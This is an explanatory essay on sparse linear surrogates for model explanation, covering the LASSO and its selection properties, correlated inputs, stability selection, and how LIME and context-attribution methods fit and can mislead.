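# Sparse linear surrogates: explaining non-linear models with the LASSO, and the limits of linear approximation

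## What a sparse linear surrogate is

A sparse linear surrogate is a weighted sum that approximates the outputs of a more complicated model. People fit one when they can run the complicated model but cannot tell from its inner workings why it produced a given output. Most of the surrogate's weights are exactly zero, and the few nonzero weights serve as the explanation.

A language model can answer a question using a text supplied with it, called the context. In an example from *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote an answer about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. We can test which sentences produced the answer by deleting some of them, running the model again, and measuring how probable the original answer still is. This works better than asking the model, because its reply would be another output that needs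 explaining.

### Masks, outputs and weights

The language model in this experiment is the explained model, the non-linear model whose outputs someone wants to understand. The experimenter can query it without seeing its internals. An input is any unit that gets its own weight, and here each sentence is an input. A mask m is a row of ones and zeros with one entry per input, where a one keeps the input and a zero removes it. The masked output f(m) is the single number the explained model returns under that mask.

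For the Antarctic answer, that number starts as the probability p that the model generates the original answer word for word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because a weighted sum can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.99 becomes about 4.6.

Ninety-eight sentences allow 2^98 masks, roughly 3 × 10^29, so nobody will ever write out f in full. The experimenter draws a few masks at random instead, tossing a coin for each sentence, records f(m) for each mask, and fits a simpler function g to the results. That simpler function is the surrogate. (Proxy model and shadow model are other names for it.) A linear surrogate has the form

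g(m) = b0 + b1·m1 + b2·m2 + … + bd·md

where d is the number of inputs, b0 is the predicted output with every input removed, and b1 to bd are the weights.

A weight of 2 on sentence 7 means the surrogate predicts that restoring the sentence will raise the explained model's masked output by 2, regardless of which other sentences are present. On the logit scale, that multiplies the odds of the original answer by about 7.4. The weight estimates how much the sentence influenced the model, which can differ from how well it supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a sentence can state the answer outright and still get a weight near zero if the model learned the fact in training and did not rely on the context for it.

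The inputs can also be words, columns of a table, training examples or parts of the model itself. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which explains classifiers of very large images, divides each image into a 16 × 16 grid, giving 256 inputs whatever the resolution. In each case the experimenter must decide what "removing" an input means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the sentence. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* replaces the image patch with the matching patch of a substitute image. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) replace the word with a placeholder.

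Each weight in the surrogate depends on how parts of the input are removed. Suppose a context mentions John, then Charlie, and then has a sentence beginning with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, which changes the meaning of a sentence that was supposed to stay the same.

### Why the list should be short

One reason to keep a surrogate sparse is that people need to be able to understand it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose paper *Why Should I Trust You?* popularized local surrogates of this kind, point out that a linear model with hundreds or thousands of contributing inputs explains nothing to a person, even though every weight can be inspected. When they asked people to choose the better of two classifiers using explanations from local surrogates, they showed at most six words per document.

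A sparse surrogate also takes fewer queries to fit, and each query means running the language model over the text. A linear surrogate for 98 sentences has 99 unknown numbers, so ordinary regression needs at least 99 queries to determine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32. That was enough because few sentences matter to any one statement. When they removed sentences one at a time, only a small number changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. If k of the d inputs matter, the number of queries needed grows roughly as k·log(d), so a context twice as long needs only slightly more queries. This helps with long texts. The Wikipedia articles in one of their question-answering datasets, Natural Questions, average 103 sentences, and the longest article in another, TyDi QA, has 872.

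The LASSO is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The inputs with non-zero weights form the selected set.

A short list doesn't by itself show that the model used few inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same method to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 queries for a median of 77 sentences. When there are fewer queries than sentences, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the penalty selects one with few non-zero entries. The list is short partly because of the model and partly because of the penalty, and a reader can't tell from the list alone how much each contributes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls to a model are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage on its own.

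### What a surrogate describes

The Antarctic surrogate is local, meaning it explains one prediction, so its weights apply only to one answer about one text. A global surrogate covers a whole dataset. For a model that predicts house prices, it would be a single weighted sum of features such as income, building age and number of rooms, fitted to the model's predictions for all the houses. Its inputs are usually the column values themselves instead of ones and zeros.

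Local and global surrogates can't replace each other. An input that matters a great deal across the dataset may be irrelevant to a particular case, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, and the reverse also happens. The terms can also be confusing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their surrogate "global" because it covers all masks of the context, including those that remove most of it. But it explains a single response, so it is local by the usual division, which Christoph Molnar's handbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses.

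A surrogate, whether local or global, is fitted to the explained model's outputs and not to the true answers. It can therefore describe a bad model accurately, which is often why people use one. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. The surrogate for one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "atheism". On a separately collected set of web pages, split evenly between the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

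In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a neural network trained on California census data accounted for 79% of the variance in true house values. A global linear surrogate fitted to the network accounted for 70% of the variance in the network's outputs, but only 57% of the variance in the true values. A linear regression fitted directly to the true values accounted for 58%.

Eshbaugh takes this as a warning against assuming that we understand a network because a surrogate approximates it closely. The near tie between 57% and 58% would be expected if the network has learned the data well, because the best linear fit to its outputs would then be almost the same as the best linear fit to the data. The surrogate loses whatever the network learned beyond that linear fit, which was presumably the reason for training a network.

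### Main effects, interactions and faithfulness

Each weight is supposed to apply "whichever other sentences happen to be present". This is a strong condition, and it fails when inputs interact. In experimental design, the main effect of an input is the change in output when that input is added, averaged over the masks used. An interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs that differs from the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter can detect an interaction between two inputs by comparing the effect of the first when the second is absent with its effect when the second is present.

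Two sentences give four masks. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | f(m), additive case | f(m), both required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

In the additive case, sentence 1 raises the output by 2 whether sentence 2 is absent (from 1 to 3) or present (from 4 to 6). Sentence 2 always adds 3. The main effects are 2 and 3 and there is no interaction, so g(m) = 1 + 2·m1 + 3·m2 matches the output in every row.

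The last column shows values one might see for the question "Where was the film's director born?" if sentence 1 names the director and sentence 2 gives the director's birthplace. Sentence 1 adds 0 without sentence 2 and 4 with it, so its main effect is the average, 2, the same as in the additive case. A sentence can therefore have the same main effect in two models that behave quite differently.

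Real models show both patterns. For the Antarctic answer, two sentences had nearly all the influence on the output, and removing both changed it by about the sum of the changes from removing each alone. The effects of words within a sentence often don't add up this way. Kang and colleagues use the review line "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" flips the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Marginal attributions, which score each input but not groups of inputs, assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, though "fails" is positive only alongside "never".

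With masks, interactions are also the only thing the best linear surrogate can miss. Each input has just two states, and a straight line passes through any two points, so no input can have a curved effect on its own.

The usual measure of how much a surrogate misses is its faithfulness, written R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of g) / (sum of squared deviations of f from its mean)

Both sums run over masks. R² is the share of the variance in f(m) across random masks that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 means the surrogate fits perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the mean. For the "both required" column, the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error is g(m) = −1 + 2·m1 + 2·m2, and the mean of f is 1.

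| Mask | f(m) | g(m) | Squared error | Squared deviation from mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 4 | 12 |

R² is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The surrogate reproduces two thirds of the variance and is wrong on all four masks.

With more than a few inputs, there are too many masks to sum over, so researchers estimate R² on a random sample. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks for each text. The sample should exclude the masks used for fitting, because a surrogate with many weights, fitted to few queries, can match its training data by chance. On new masks, a poor surrogate can have an R² below zero.

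Low R² values occur in practice. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) fitted LASSO surrogates around three predictions of one model, trained on simulated data whose relevant columns were known. The surrogates had R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. In the worst-fitting one, a column of pure noise made the largest contribution, although Hall leaves open whether the surrogate or the model was at fault. Hall recommends reporting a measure of fit with every such explanation and treating a poor fit as informative, since it often indicates strong non-linearity or interactions.

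More queries do not always improve a poor fit. In the experiments of *ProxySPEX* (2025), the faithfulness of LASSO surrogates levelled off as the number of masks grew, while a surrogate that could also represent interactions kept improving. Interpreting a short list of weights therefore requires knowing which inputs the LASSO selects and why, and how much of the model's behaviour a sum of separate effects can reproduce at all.

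## How the L1 penalty selects a few inputs

Robert Tibshirani introduced the LASSO under that name in 1996, in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. The letters stand for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator". It finds the weights b that minimise

(1/2n)·||y − Xb||² + λ·||b||₁

Here n is the number of queries and y is the list of n recorded outputs. X is a table with one row per query and one column per input, and b is the list of d weights, so Xb is the list of the surrogate's predictions. The term ||y − Xb||² is the sum of squared errors. Dividing by n gives the average, and the factor of ½ only simplifies the algebra. The term ||b||₁, the L1 norm, is |b1| + |b2| + … + |bd|. The experimenter picks λ ≥ 0, which sets how heavily the L1 norm is weighted relative to the squared error.

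Before fitting, the experimenter subtracts the mean from y and from every column of X, then divides each column of X by its standard deviation. Centring removes the constant b0 from the fit, so it isn't penalised. Scaling matters because the penalty depends on units. A column of prices in dollars needs a weight a thousand times smaller than the same column in thousands of dollars, so without scaling its penalty would also be a thousand times smaller. A coin-toss mask column has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so centring and scaling turn its zeros and ones into −1 and 1. Doubling a fitted weight therefore gives the effect of adding the input.

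Values of λ from different papers are often not comparable, because some authors leave out the factor 1/2n, which makes the equivalent λ 2n times as large. Others drop λ and minimise the squared error subject to a cap on ||b||₁, which gives the same family of solutions.

### Soft thresholding

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the columns of X are uncorrelated. Write c_j for the average product of column j and y. If y also has standard deviation 1, this is the correlation between input j and the output, and it is also the weight that ordinary least squares would give the input. The objective then splits into d separate problems, one per input, each of which is to minimise

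½·b_j² − c_j·b_j + λ·|b_j|

For positive b_j the slope of this expression is b_j − c_j + λ, which is zero at b_j = c_j − λ. That point is positive only if c_j is larger than λ. For negative b_j the same calculation gives c_j + λ, which works only if c_j is below −λ. When c_j lies between −λ and λ, the expression rises in both directions away from zero, so the best weight is exactly zero. In one line:

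b_j = sign(c_j)·max(|c_j| − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Each weight moves towards zero by λ, stopping if it reaches zero. The table shows the results for five uncorrelated inputs with λ = 0.10, alongside those of two older methods.

| Correlation with the output | LASSO | Ridge regression | Best subset of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.364 | 0.40 |
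| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.15 |
| −0.05 | 0 | −0.045 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights. With a penalty of (λ/2)·(b1² + … + bd²), it divides every weight by 1 + λ, here 1.1, so none of them reaches zero. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so even an input with a correlation of 0.02 gets a small weight. The L1 penalty has slope λ all the way to zero. If an input's correlation is below λ, giving it any weight would add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so its weight stays at zero.

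Best-subset selection searches for the set of k inputs with the smallest squared error and doesn't shrink their weights. This is easy when the inputs are uncorrelated, because the best set is the k inputs most strongly correlated with the output. When inputs are correlated, the usefulness of each one depends on which others are in the set, so the search has to compare whole sets. A context of 98 sentences has about 68 million sets of five and about 14 trillion sets of ten. The LASSO objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum, and a computer can minimise it quickly even for thousands of inputs.

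Shrinkage distorts the relative sizes of the weights. The first input in the table has six times the weight of the third under least squares, but sixteen times under the LASSO, because subtracting 0.10 from both weights removes a larger fraction of the smaller one. Someone who reads LASSO weights as relative importance will underrate the weaker selected inputs.

### The optimality condition and the path of solutions

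When inputs are correlated, no formula gives each weight separately, but a simple test shows whether a set of weights is the LASSO solution. The test uses the average product of each input's column with the residual, y − Xb, which is the part of y that the surrogate doesn't explain. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) calls this average the current correlation, although the residual isn't rescaled as it would be for a true correlation. The weights pass the test if every selected input has a current correlation of λ, or −λ if its weight is negative, and every other input has one between −λ and λ.

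Slightly raising a positive weight lowers the error term at a rate equal to the input's correlation with the residual, the part of the output not yet explained, and raises the penalty at rate λ. For a selected input, this correlation must equal λ. If it were higher, a larger weight would improve the objective, and if it were lower, a smaller weight would. In the table, the first input has correlation 0.90 with the output and weight 0.80, which leaves a correlation of 0.10 with the residual. An input can therefore correlate strongly with the output and still be left out if the selected inputs already account for most of what it could explain.

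The same condition shows how the solution changes as λ falls. When λ is above 0.90, all five weights in the example are zero. Just below 0.90 the first input enters, and its weight grows to 0.50 by λ = 0.40, where the second input enters. At λ = 0.15 the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the third input enters. At λ = 0 all five weights have their least-squares values. Between these points each weight changes linearly with λ, so a computer only has to find the points where the selected set changes.

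Least-angle regression, the algorithm of Efron and colleagues, finds those points. It starts with every weight at zero and raises the weight of the input most correlated with the output. As that weight grows, the input's correlation with the residual shrinks until another input ties with it. The algorithm then moves both weights in the direction that keeps the two correlations equal until a third input ties, and so on. Forward selection, an older method, gives the first input its full least-squares weight before considering any other, which can exclude a useful input merely because it resembles the first.

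Unmodified least-angle regression can differ slightly from the LASSO because it doesn't force each weight to have the same sign as its input's current correlation. Efron and colleagues proved that it matches the LASSO if it drops an input from the moving group when that input's weight hits zero, then continues. Their main example has 442 diabetes patients, ten measurements per patient, and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. Body mass index entered first, then one of the blood serum measurements, then blood pressure, then another serum measurement. This second serum measurement dropped out near the end of the path and came back a step later, so the full LASSO path took 12 steps instead of 10. A cruder method that nudges one weight at a time took 6,000 steps to trace nearly the same curves.

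The whole path takes about as much computation as a single least-squares fit. This efficiency helped the method spread. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) cites a 2004 comment by Madigan and Ridgeway that the LASSO had little effect on statistical practice before then because the original algorithm was inefficient and later ones were complicated.

### Choosing λ and refitting

The path contains selected sets of many sizes, and the experimenter has to pick one. LIME, the local method of Ribeiro and colleagues, takes a fixed number of inputs from the path. Experimenters more often use cross-validation. They split the queries into, say, ten groups, compute the path from nine, and measure the squared error on the tenth at every value of λ. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then choose the λ with the lowest average error.

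That λ is good for prediction but usually too small for selection. In the five-input example, the LASSO surrogate with λ = 0.10 reproduces 96.25% of the variance in the output. The same three inputs with unshrunk weights would reproduce 99.25%, and all five would reproduce 99.54%. Nearly all the loss comes from shrinking the weights of the inputs that matter, so lowering λ improves predictions even when it adds worthless inputs.

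Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, tested the LASSO on data in which most inputs were known to be irrelevant. The data came from 115 samples of a bacterium and recorded each sample's rate of vitamin B2 production and the activity of 4,088 genes. They kept six genes strongly associated with vitamin production and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across samples, which removed any link between those genes and the output. The LASSO with a cross-validated λ still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

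Refitting uses the LASSO only to pick the inputs, then sets their weights by ordinary least squares on those inputs alone. In the example, this restores the weights to 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) builds local surrogates for tabular models this way because LASSO weights are biased towards zero. On the diabetes data, Efron and colleagues found that refitting raised R² by only about 0.01, from about 0.50, once at least four inputs were included. They also point out that refitting always improves the fit to the training data but may not improve accuracy on new data. Refitting also cannot bring back an input that the LASSO wrongly left out.

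### When the LASSO finds the right inputs

Suppose the output really is a weighted sum of s of the d inputs, plus random noise. We can then ask mathematically whether the LASSO gives non-zero weights, with the right signs, to exactly those s inputs.

The optimality condition gives a rough estimate of the number of queries, n, that this takes. Suppose the LASSO has so far selected only the s relevant inputs, and all inputs are independent. Each relevant input keeps a correlation of λ with the residual, so the residual still contains about λ times each of them. The variance of this leftover is about s·λ². An irrelevant input will correlate with the leftover by chance, typically by about λ·√(s/n). Among d − s irrelevant inputs, the largest chance correlation is about √(2·log(d − s)) times the typical one, where log is the natural logarithm. The LASSO leaves them all out only if this largest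 correlation is below λ. The λ cancels, which gives n > 2s·log(d − s).

Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, proved the exact version for tables X filled with independent draws from a normal distribution:

n > 2s·log(d − s) + s + 1

As problems grow, the chance of recovering the right set of inputs approaches one above this threshold if λ is chosen suitably, and approaches zero below it for any λ. In his simulations with 128, 256 and 512 inputs, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted threshold, and more steeply for larger problems.

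For the 98-sentence Antarctic context, the formula gives 22 queries if two sentences matter, 32 if three do, 42 if four do and 52 if five do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32. If three sentences matter out of 872, the formula gives only 45. These figures are guides, since the theorem describes large problems and counts a list with one wrong entry as a failure. It also assumes normally distributed entries, whereas masks contain only zeros and ones. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) partly addresses this by proving the same threshold for random tables in which most entries are zero.

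The penalty strength λ has to exceed the largest chance correlation between an irrelevant input and the noise, or the LASSO selects irrelevant inputs. It also has to be well below the smallest true weight, or soft thresholding removes a relevant input. With 32 queries and 98 inputs, the largest chance correlation with the noise is about half the noise's standard deviation, so the LASSO cannot detect weaker effects. In a surrogate, most of this noise is the part of the model's behaviour that a weighted sum cannot reproduce.

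More queries don't help if the relevant and irrelevant inputs are correlated in the wrong way. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give an example with 1,000 rows and three inputs. The output is 2·x1 + 3·x2 plus noise. The third input plays no part in it, but it overlaps with the other two:

x3 = ⅔·x1 + ⅔·x2 + ⅓·e

where e is independent noise. All three inputs have variance 1. The average product with the output is 2 for x1, 3 for x2 and about 3.33 for x3, so the irrelevant input enters the path first. It also never leaves. If only x1 and x2 had weights, each would have a current correlation of λ, and x3 would have ⅔λ + ⅔λ = 4λ/3, which breaks the optimality condition. With unlimited data and λ = 0.10, the weights come out at 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. One unit of weight on x3 does the work of two thirds of a unit on each of the others, so using it lowers the penalty.

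If the true weight of x1 is −2 instead of 2, the two contributions cancel, x3 has a current correlation of about zero, and the LASSO can leave it out. Zhao and Yu call the general rule the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one regresses each irrelevant input on the relevant ones, multiplies each coefficient by the sign of that relevant input's true weight, and adds up the results. If the total for every irrelevant input lies strictly between −1 and 1, the LASSO finds the right set given enough data. It is unreliable if any total lies outside that range, regardless of the amount of data or the choice of λ.

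Checking this condition requires knowing which inputs are relevant, but Zhao and Yu derive simpler conditions that guarantee it. It always holds when the inputs are uncorrelated. It also holds when every correlation between inputs is clearly smaller than 1/(2s − 1), where s is the number of relevant inputs. This limit is 0.33 for two relevant inputs and 0.11 for five, which is demanding for most real datasets. When Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices for 32 inputs, 83.1% met the original condition with four relevant inputs and 22.3% with eight. For 256 inputs, 19.5% met it with 32 relevant inputs and none did with 64.

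When there are many more queries than inputs, selecting inputs may not require the LASSO. In Zhao and Yu's simulations with large samples, fitting ordinary least squares and discarding the small weights picked the right inputs as often as the LASSO did. The LASSO seemed to do better in small samples, which are usual when explaining a language model.

### Nearly identical inputs

Suppose a table of houses has two columns for floor area, one from the land register and one from the estate agent's listing, with a correlation of 0.99. In one sample, the register's figure has a correlation of 0.80 with the predicted price, and the agent's figure has 0.79. With λ = 0.10, the LASSO gives the register's figure a weight of 0.70. The agent's figure then has a current correlation of 0.79 − 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.097, just under λ, so its weight is zero. In another sample the two correlations might be swapped,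 in which case the agent's figure would get a weight of 0.70 and the register's would get zero. With 100 houses, the difference between the two correlations varies by about 0.014 by chance, which is more than the 0.01 that separates them here.

A reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two surrogates about which column the model uses. The surrogates predict almost equally well, so a measure of fit won't reveal the problem. If the columns were identical, every way of dividing 0.70 between them would have the same error and penalty, so the LASSO would have no unique solution.

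Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding a ridge penalty to the LASSO penalty:

(1/2n)·||y − Xb||² + λ₁·||b||₁ + (λ₂/2)·(b1² + … + bd²)

The squared term is smaller when two similar inputs share a weight than when one of them carries it all. Two weights of 0.35 have squares that add up to 0.245, while 0.70 and 0 give 0.49. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.10, the floor-area columns get these weights:

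| Method | Register 0.80, agent 0.79 | Register 0.79, agent 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO | 0.70 and 0 | 0 and 0.70 |
| Elastic net | 0.38 and 0.29 | 0.29 and 0.38 |

The elastic net still sets weak inputs to zero, but it tends to select or drop strongly correlated inputs together. It also removes a limit of the LASSO that Zou mentions in slides on the method. The LASSO can't select more inputs than there are queries, so a LASSO surrogate fitted to 32 queries can never list more than 32 sentences. However, the elastic net produces longer lists and requires choosing a second penalty. It also divides the weight of a cause that appears in several columns among those columns, so each looks less important than the cause is.

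Stability selection leaves the objective alone and tests how much the list depends on the sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw a random half of the data, run the LASSO, note which inputs it selects, and repeat this about 100 times. They keep the inputs whose selection frequency exceeds a cutoff π, and report that results vary little for cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9. If q is the average number of inputs selected per run, the expected number of false inputs on the final list is at most

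q² / ((2π − 1)·d)

For 98 inputs, five selections per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 25/(0.8 × 98), or about 0.32. It holds if the LASSO does no worse than random guessing and if every irrelevant input is equally likely to be selected. Real data rarely satisfy the second assumption exactly, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

With 100 half-samples, the procedure takes about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation when inputs outnumber observations. For a surrogate, this is still little computing, because every run reuses the existing masks and outputs, so the explained model doesn't have to run again.

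On the vitamin data, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones. All six stood out in a version called the randomised LASSO, which penalises a random subset of the inputs more heavily in each run. An input like x3 in the example above, which is selected only because it stands in for two others, drops out in runs where its penalty is heavy. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that this version can find the right inputs even when the irrepresentable condition fails. Their proof requires roughly that no small group of inputs is close to being redundant, a condition that *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) describes as much weaker.

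The two floor-area columns also violate that condition, and stability selection may drop both. Each is selected in about half of the runs, which would fall below a cutoff of 0.6, even though floor area matters in every run. Anyone who looks at the selection frequencies can still see the tie. For related inputs, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest counting how often at least one member of a group is selected.

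Other resampling schemes differ mainly in how they draw the samples and how strict they are. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) describes several, including Bolasso, which keeps only the inputs that the LASSO selects in every resampled dataset, and a variant of stability selection that uses both halves of each random split. Bolasso would be even more likely to drop the floor-area columns.

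### Random masks and rows of real data

Surrogates fitted to random masks largely avoid these difficulties because the experimenter creates the table X. A separate coin toss decides whether each sentence stays, so any two columns are independent, even for two sentences that say the same thing. (Such sentences may interact, since either could be enough on its own, but that is a separate problem.) Because the columns are independent, the irrepresentable condition holds as the number of masks grows, whichever inputs matter.

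This may not hold in a small sample, where mask columns can be correlated by chance. The chance correlation between two columns is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.18 for 32 masks and 0.03 for 1,000. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs of columns, and with 32 masks the most correlated pair will usually have a correlation of around 0.6. A new set of masks can therefore produce a somewhat different list of selected sentences. Drawing more masks reduces this variation but requires more queries.

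More rows of real data don't have the same effect, because the two measures of floor area are correlated in real houses, and a larger table only gives a more precise estimate of that correlation. An experimenter could query the model on artificial rows in which every column varies independently, but many of those rows would describe impossible houses, such as one with 50 square metres in the register and 300 in the listing. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it behaves on real ones.

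BELLA (Radulovic et al.) instead builds its surrogates using only real rows close to the case being explained, partly because methods that generate random data can explain the same prediction differently on different runs. To deal with correlation, it removes columns before running the LASSO. It computes each column's variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other columns predict that one, and keeps only columns with a value below 10.

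The floor-area columns each have a factor of about 50. Taken literally, the rule removes both, so floor area disappears from the explanation unless the analyst drops one column at a time and recomputes the factors. Zhao and Yu's three inputs have factors of 5, 5 and 9, so all three pass, and the LASSO then selects the irrelevant one, x3, first. With 1,000 rows, BELLA's final least-squares refit would typically bring the weight of x3 to within about 0.1 of zero, compared with about 2 and 3 for the relevant inputs, but x3 would still be among the selected inputs.

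## Local surrogates for one prediction: LIME and its successors

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016 to explain single predictions of any classifier. Their version uses the LASSO path to choose the inputs, but the standard software skips the LASSO unless the user asks for it. LIME's weights also depend heavily on how the masks are drawn and how much each mask counts, and neither choice involves the penalty.

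### The procedure

LIME uses inputs that a person can read, whatever the model uses internally. A text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, but LIME's inputs are the distinct words of the text, and removing a word deletes every occurrence of it. In an image, the inputs are superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and removing one means painting it grey. These inputs limit what a surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so no list of patches can explain the label.

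Next, LIME draws masks. For text, it first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which ones (Mardaoui and Garreau, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, 2021). In a 100-word text, it therefore removes 5 words as often as 50, whereas tossing a coin for each word would nearly always leave between 40 and 60.

As a side effect, the columns of the mask table are no longer independent, because a mask that keeps one word probably keeps many. In a long text, about half of the masks keep a given word and about a third keep a given pair, whereas independent coin tosses would keep the pair in a quarter. The correlation between any two columns is therefore about 1/3. The irrepresentable condition still holds before any distance weighting. With s relevant words, the total for an irrelevant word is at most s/(s + 2), which is 0.71 for five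 words and approaches 1 as more words matter.

Each mask then gets a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

π = exp(−D²/σ²)

The kernel width is σ. When σ is small, only masks close to the original input get much weight. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest Euclidean distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate g with at most K non-zero weights that minimises the sum of π·(f(m) − g(m))² over the masks. Solving this exactly is the best-subset problem again, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with a procedure they call K-LASSO. It multiplies each row of the mask table and its output by √π, follows the LASSO path until K inputs have entered, and then refits those K by least squares. The output f(m) is the probability of a class, not its logit, and each class gets its own surrogate.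 On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 masks took under three seconds. Explaining one image prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

### What the software does

According to its documentation, the LIME Python package uses ridge regression by default for the final fit. The LASSO path is one of several options for choosing inputs, but the default option, "auto", never uses it. If the explanation is limited to six inputs or fewer, "auto" runs forward selection. For higher limits, it fits all the inputs at once and keeps those with the largest product of weight and original value. The default limit for tables is ten, so they get the second method unless the user changes the settings. For images the default limit is 100,000 patches, which in practice means no selection, and the display function shows the top five.

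The manual for the R version on CRAN, R's package archive, gives the same rule. *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)*, a documentation page for the PiML toolkit, describes an exception that fits a LASSO as the local model itself.

Research papers differ on which regression method LIME uses. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) calls the LASSO "often the default solver", which fits the 2016 LIME paper. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) defines LIME as a ridge regression, which fits the LIME package.

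The difference is often small in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the squared-error term grows with the number of masks, while the ridge penalty stays fixed at λ = 1. With 5,000 masks and a few dozen words, the fit is close to ordinary least squares. The small classifiers that LIME was built for also take little compute to query, so the masks usually far outnumber the inputs. Zhao and Yu found that discarding small weights worked as well as the LASSO in that case.

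### What the weights converge to

LIME's weights are random because it samples its masks at random. Garreau, von Luxburg and Mardaoui derived the values that the weights converge to as the number of masks grows. Their analyses leave out the selection step and the penalty, so the results apply to a weighted least-squares fit on all the inputs.

For tables, LIME's default is to cut each numeric column at its quartiles. An input is 1 if a sampled row falls in the same quarter of that column as the row being explained, and 0 otherwise. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyse this version for an explained model that is exactly linear, and they find that each weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that column. Their formula can be rearranged into

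weight of column j = a_j × (mean of column j inside the quarter − mean outside it)

where a_j is the model's coefficient and the means are over the distance-weighted samples. The factor in brackets can be zero or negative, and it depends on the kernel width.

Suppose floor area, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has coefficient 1 in a price model, and the house being explained has the value 0.5. Its quarter runs from 0 to 0.67. The formula gives these weights:

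| Kernel width | Weight of floor area |
| --- | --- |
| Very wide | 0.43 |
| 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.27 |

With a narrow kernel, most samples lie near 0.5, which is above the middle of the quarter. Most samples outside the quarter are then just above its upper edge, so they have larger floor areas than those inside, and the weight turns negative. The model is linear and its prediction rises with floor area everywhere, yet the surrogate can show a positive effect, no effect or a negative one. Garreau and von Luxburg warn specifically about the surrogate showing no effect, because an important column then disappears from the explanation.

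They also show that the surrogate's error generally stays above zero even for a linear model, because the surrogate has only one value for the whole quarter while the model's output changes within it. Cutting columns into quarters is optional. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without it, LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients as the number of samples grows, provided the samples are drawn from a normal distribution around the row.

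For text, the inputs are words that are either present or absent, so the problem of dividing values into quarters does not arise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights converge to a fixed vector. The number of masks their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with exp(10/σ²), where σ is the width. At the default σ of 0.25, the second factor alone is above 10^69. In their experiments, 5,000 masks were enough to bring the weights close to the predicted values, so the bound is useful mainly for showing whether the required number of masks rises or falls as these quantities change. They suspect that the bound's dependence on text length is too pessimistic.

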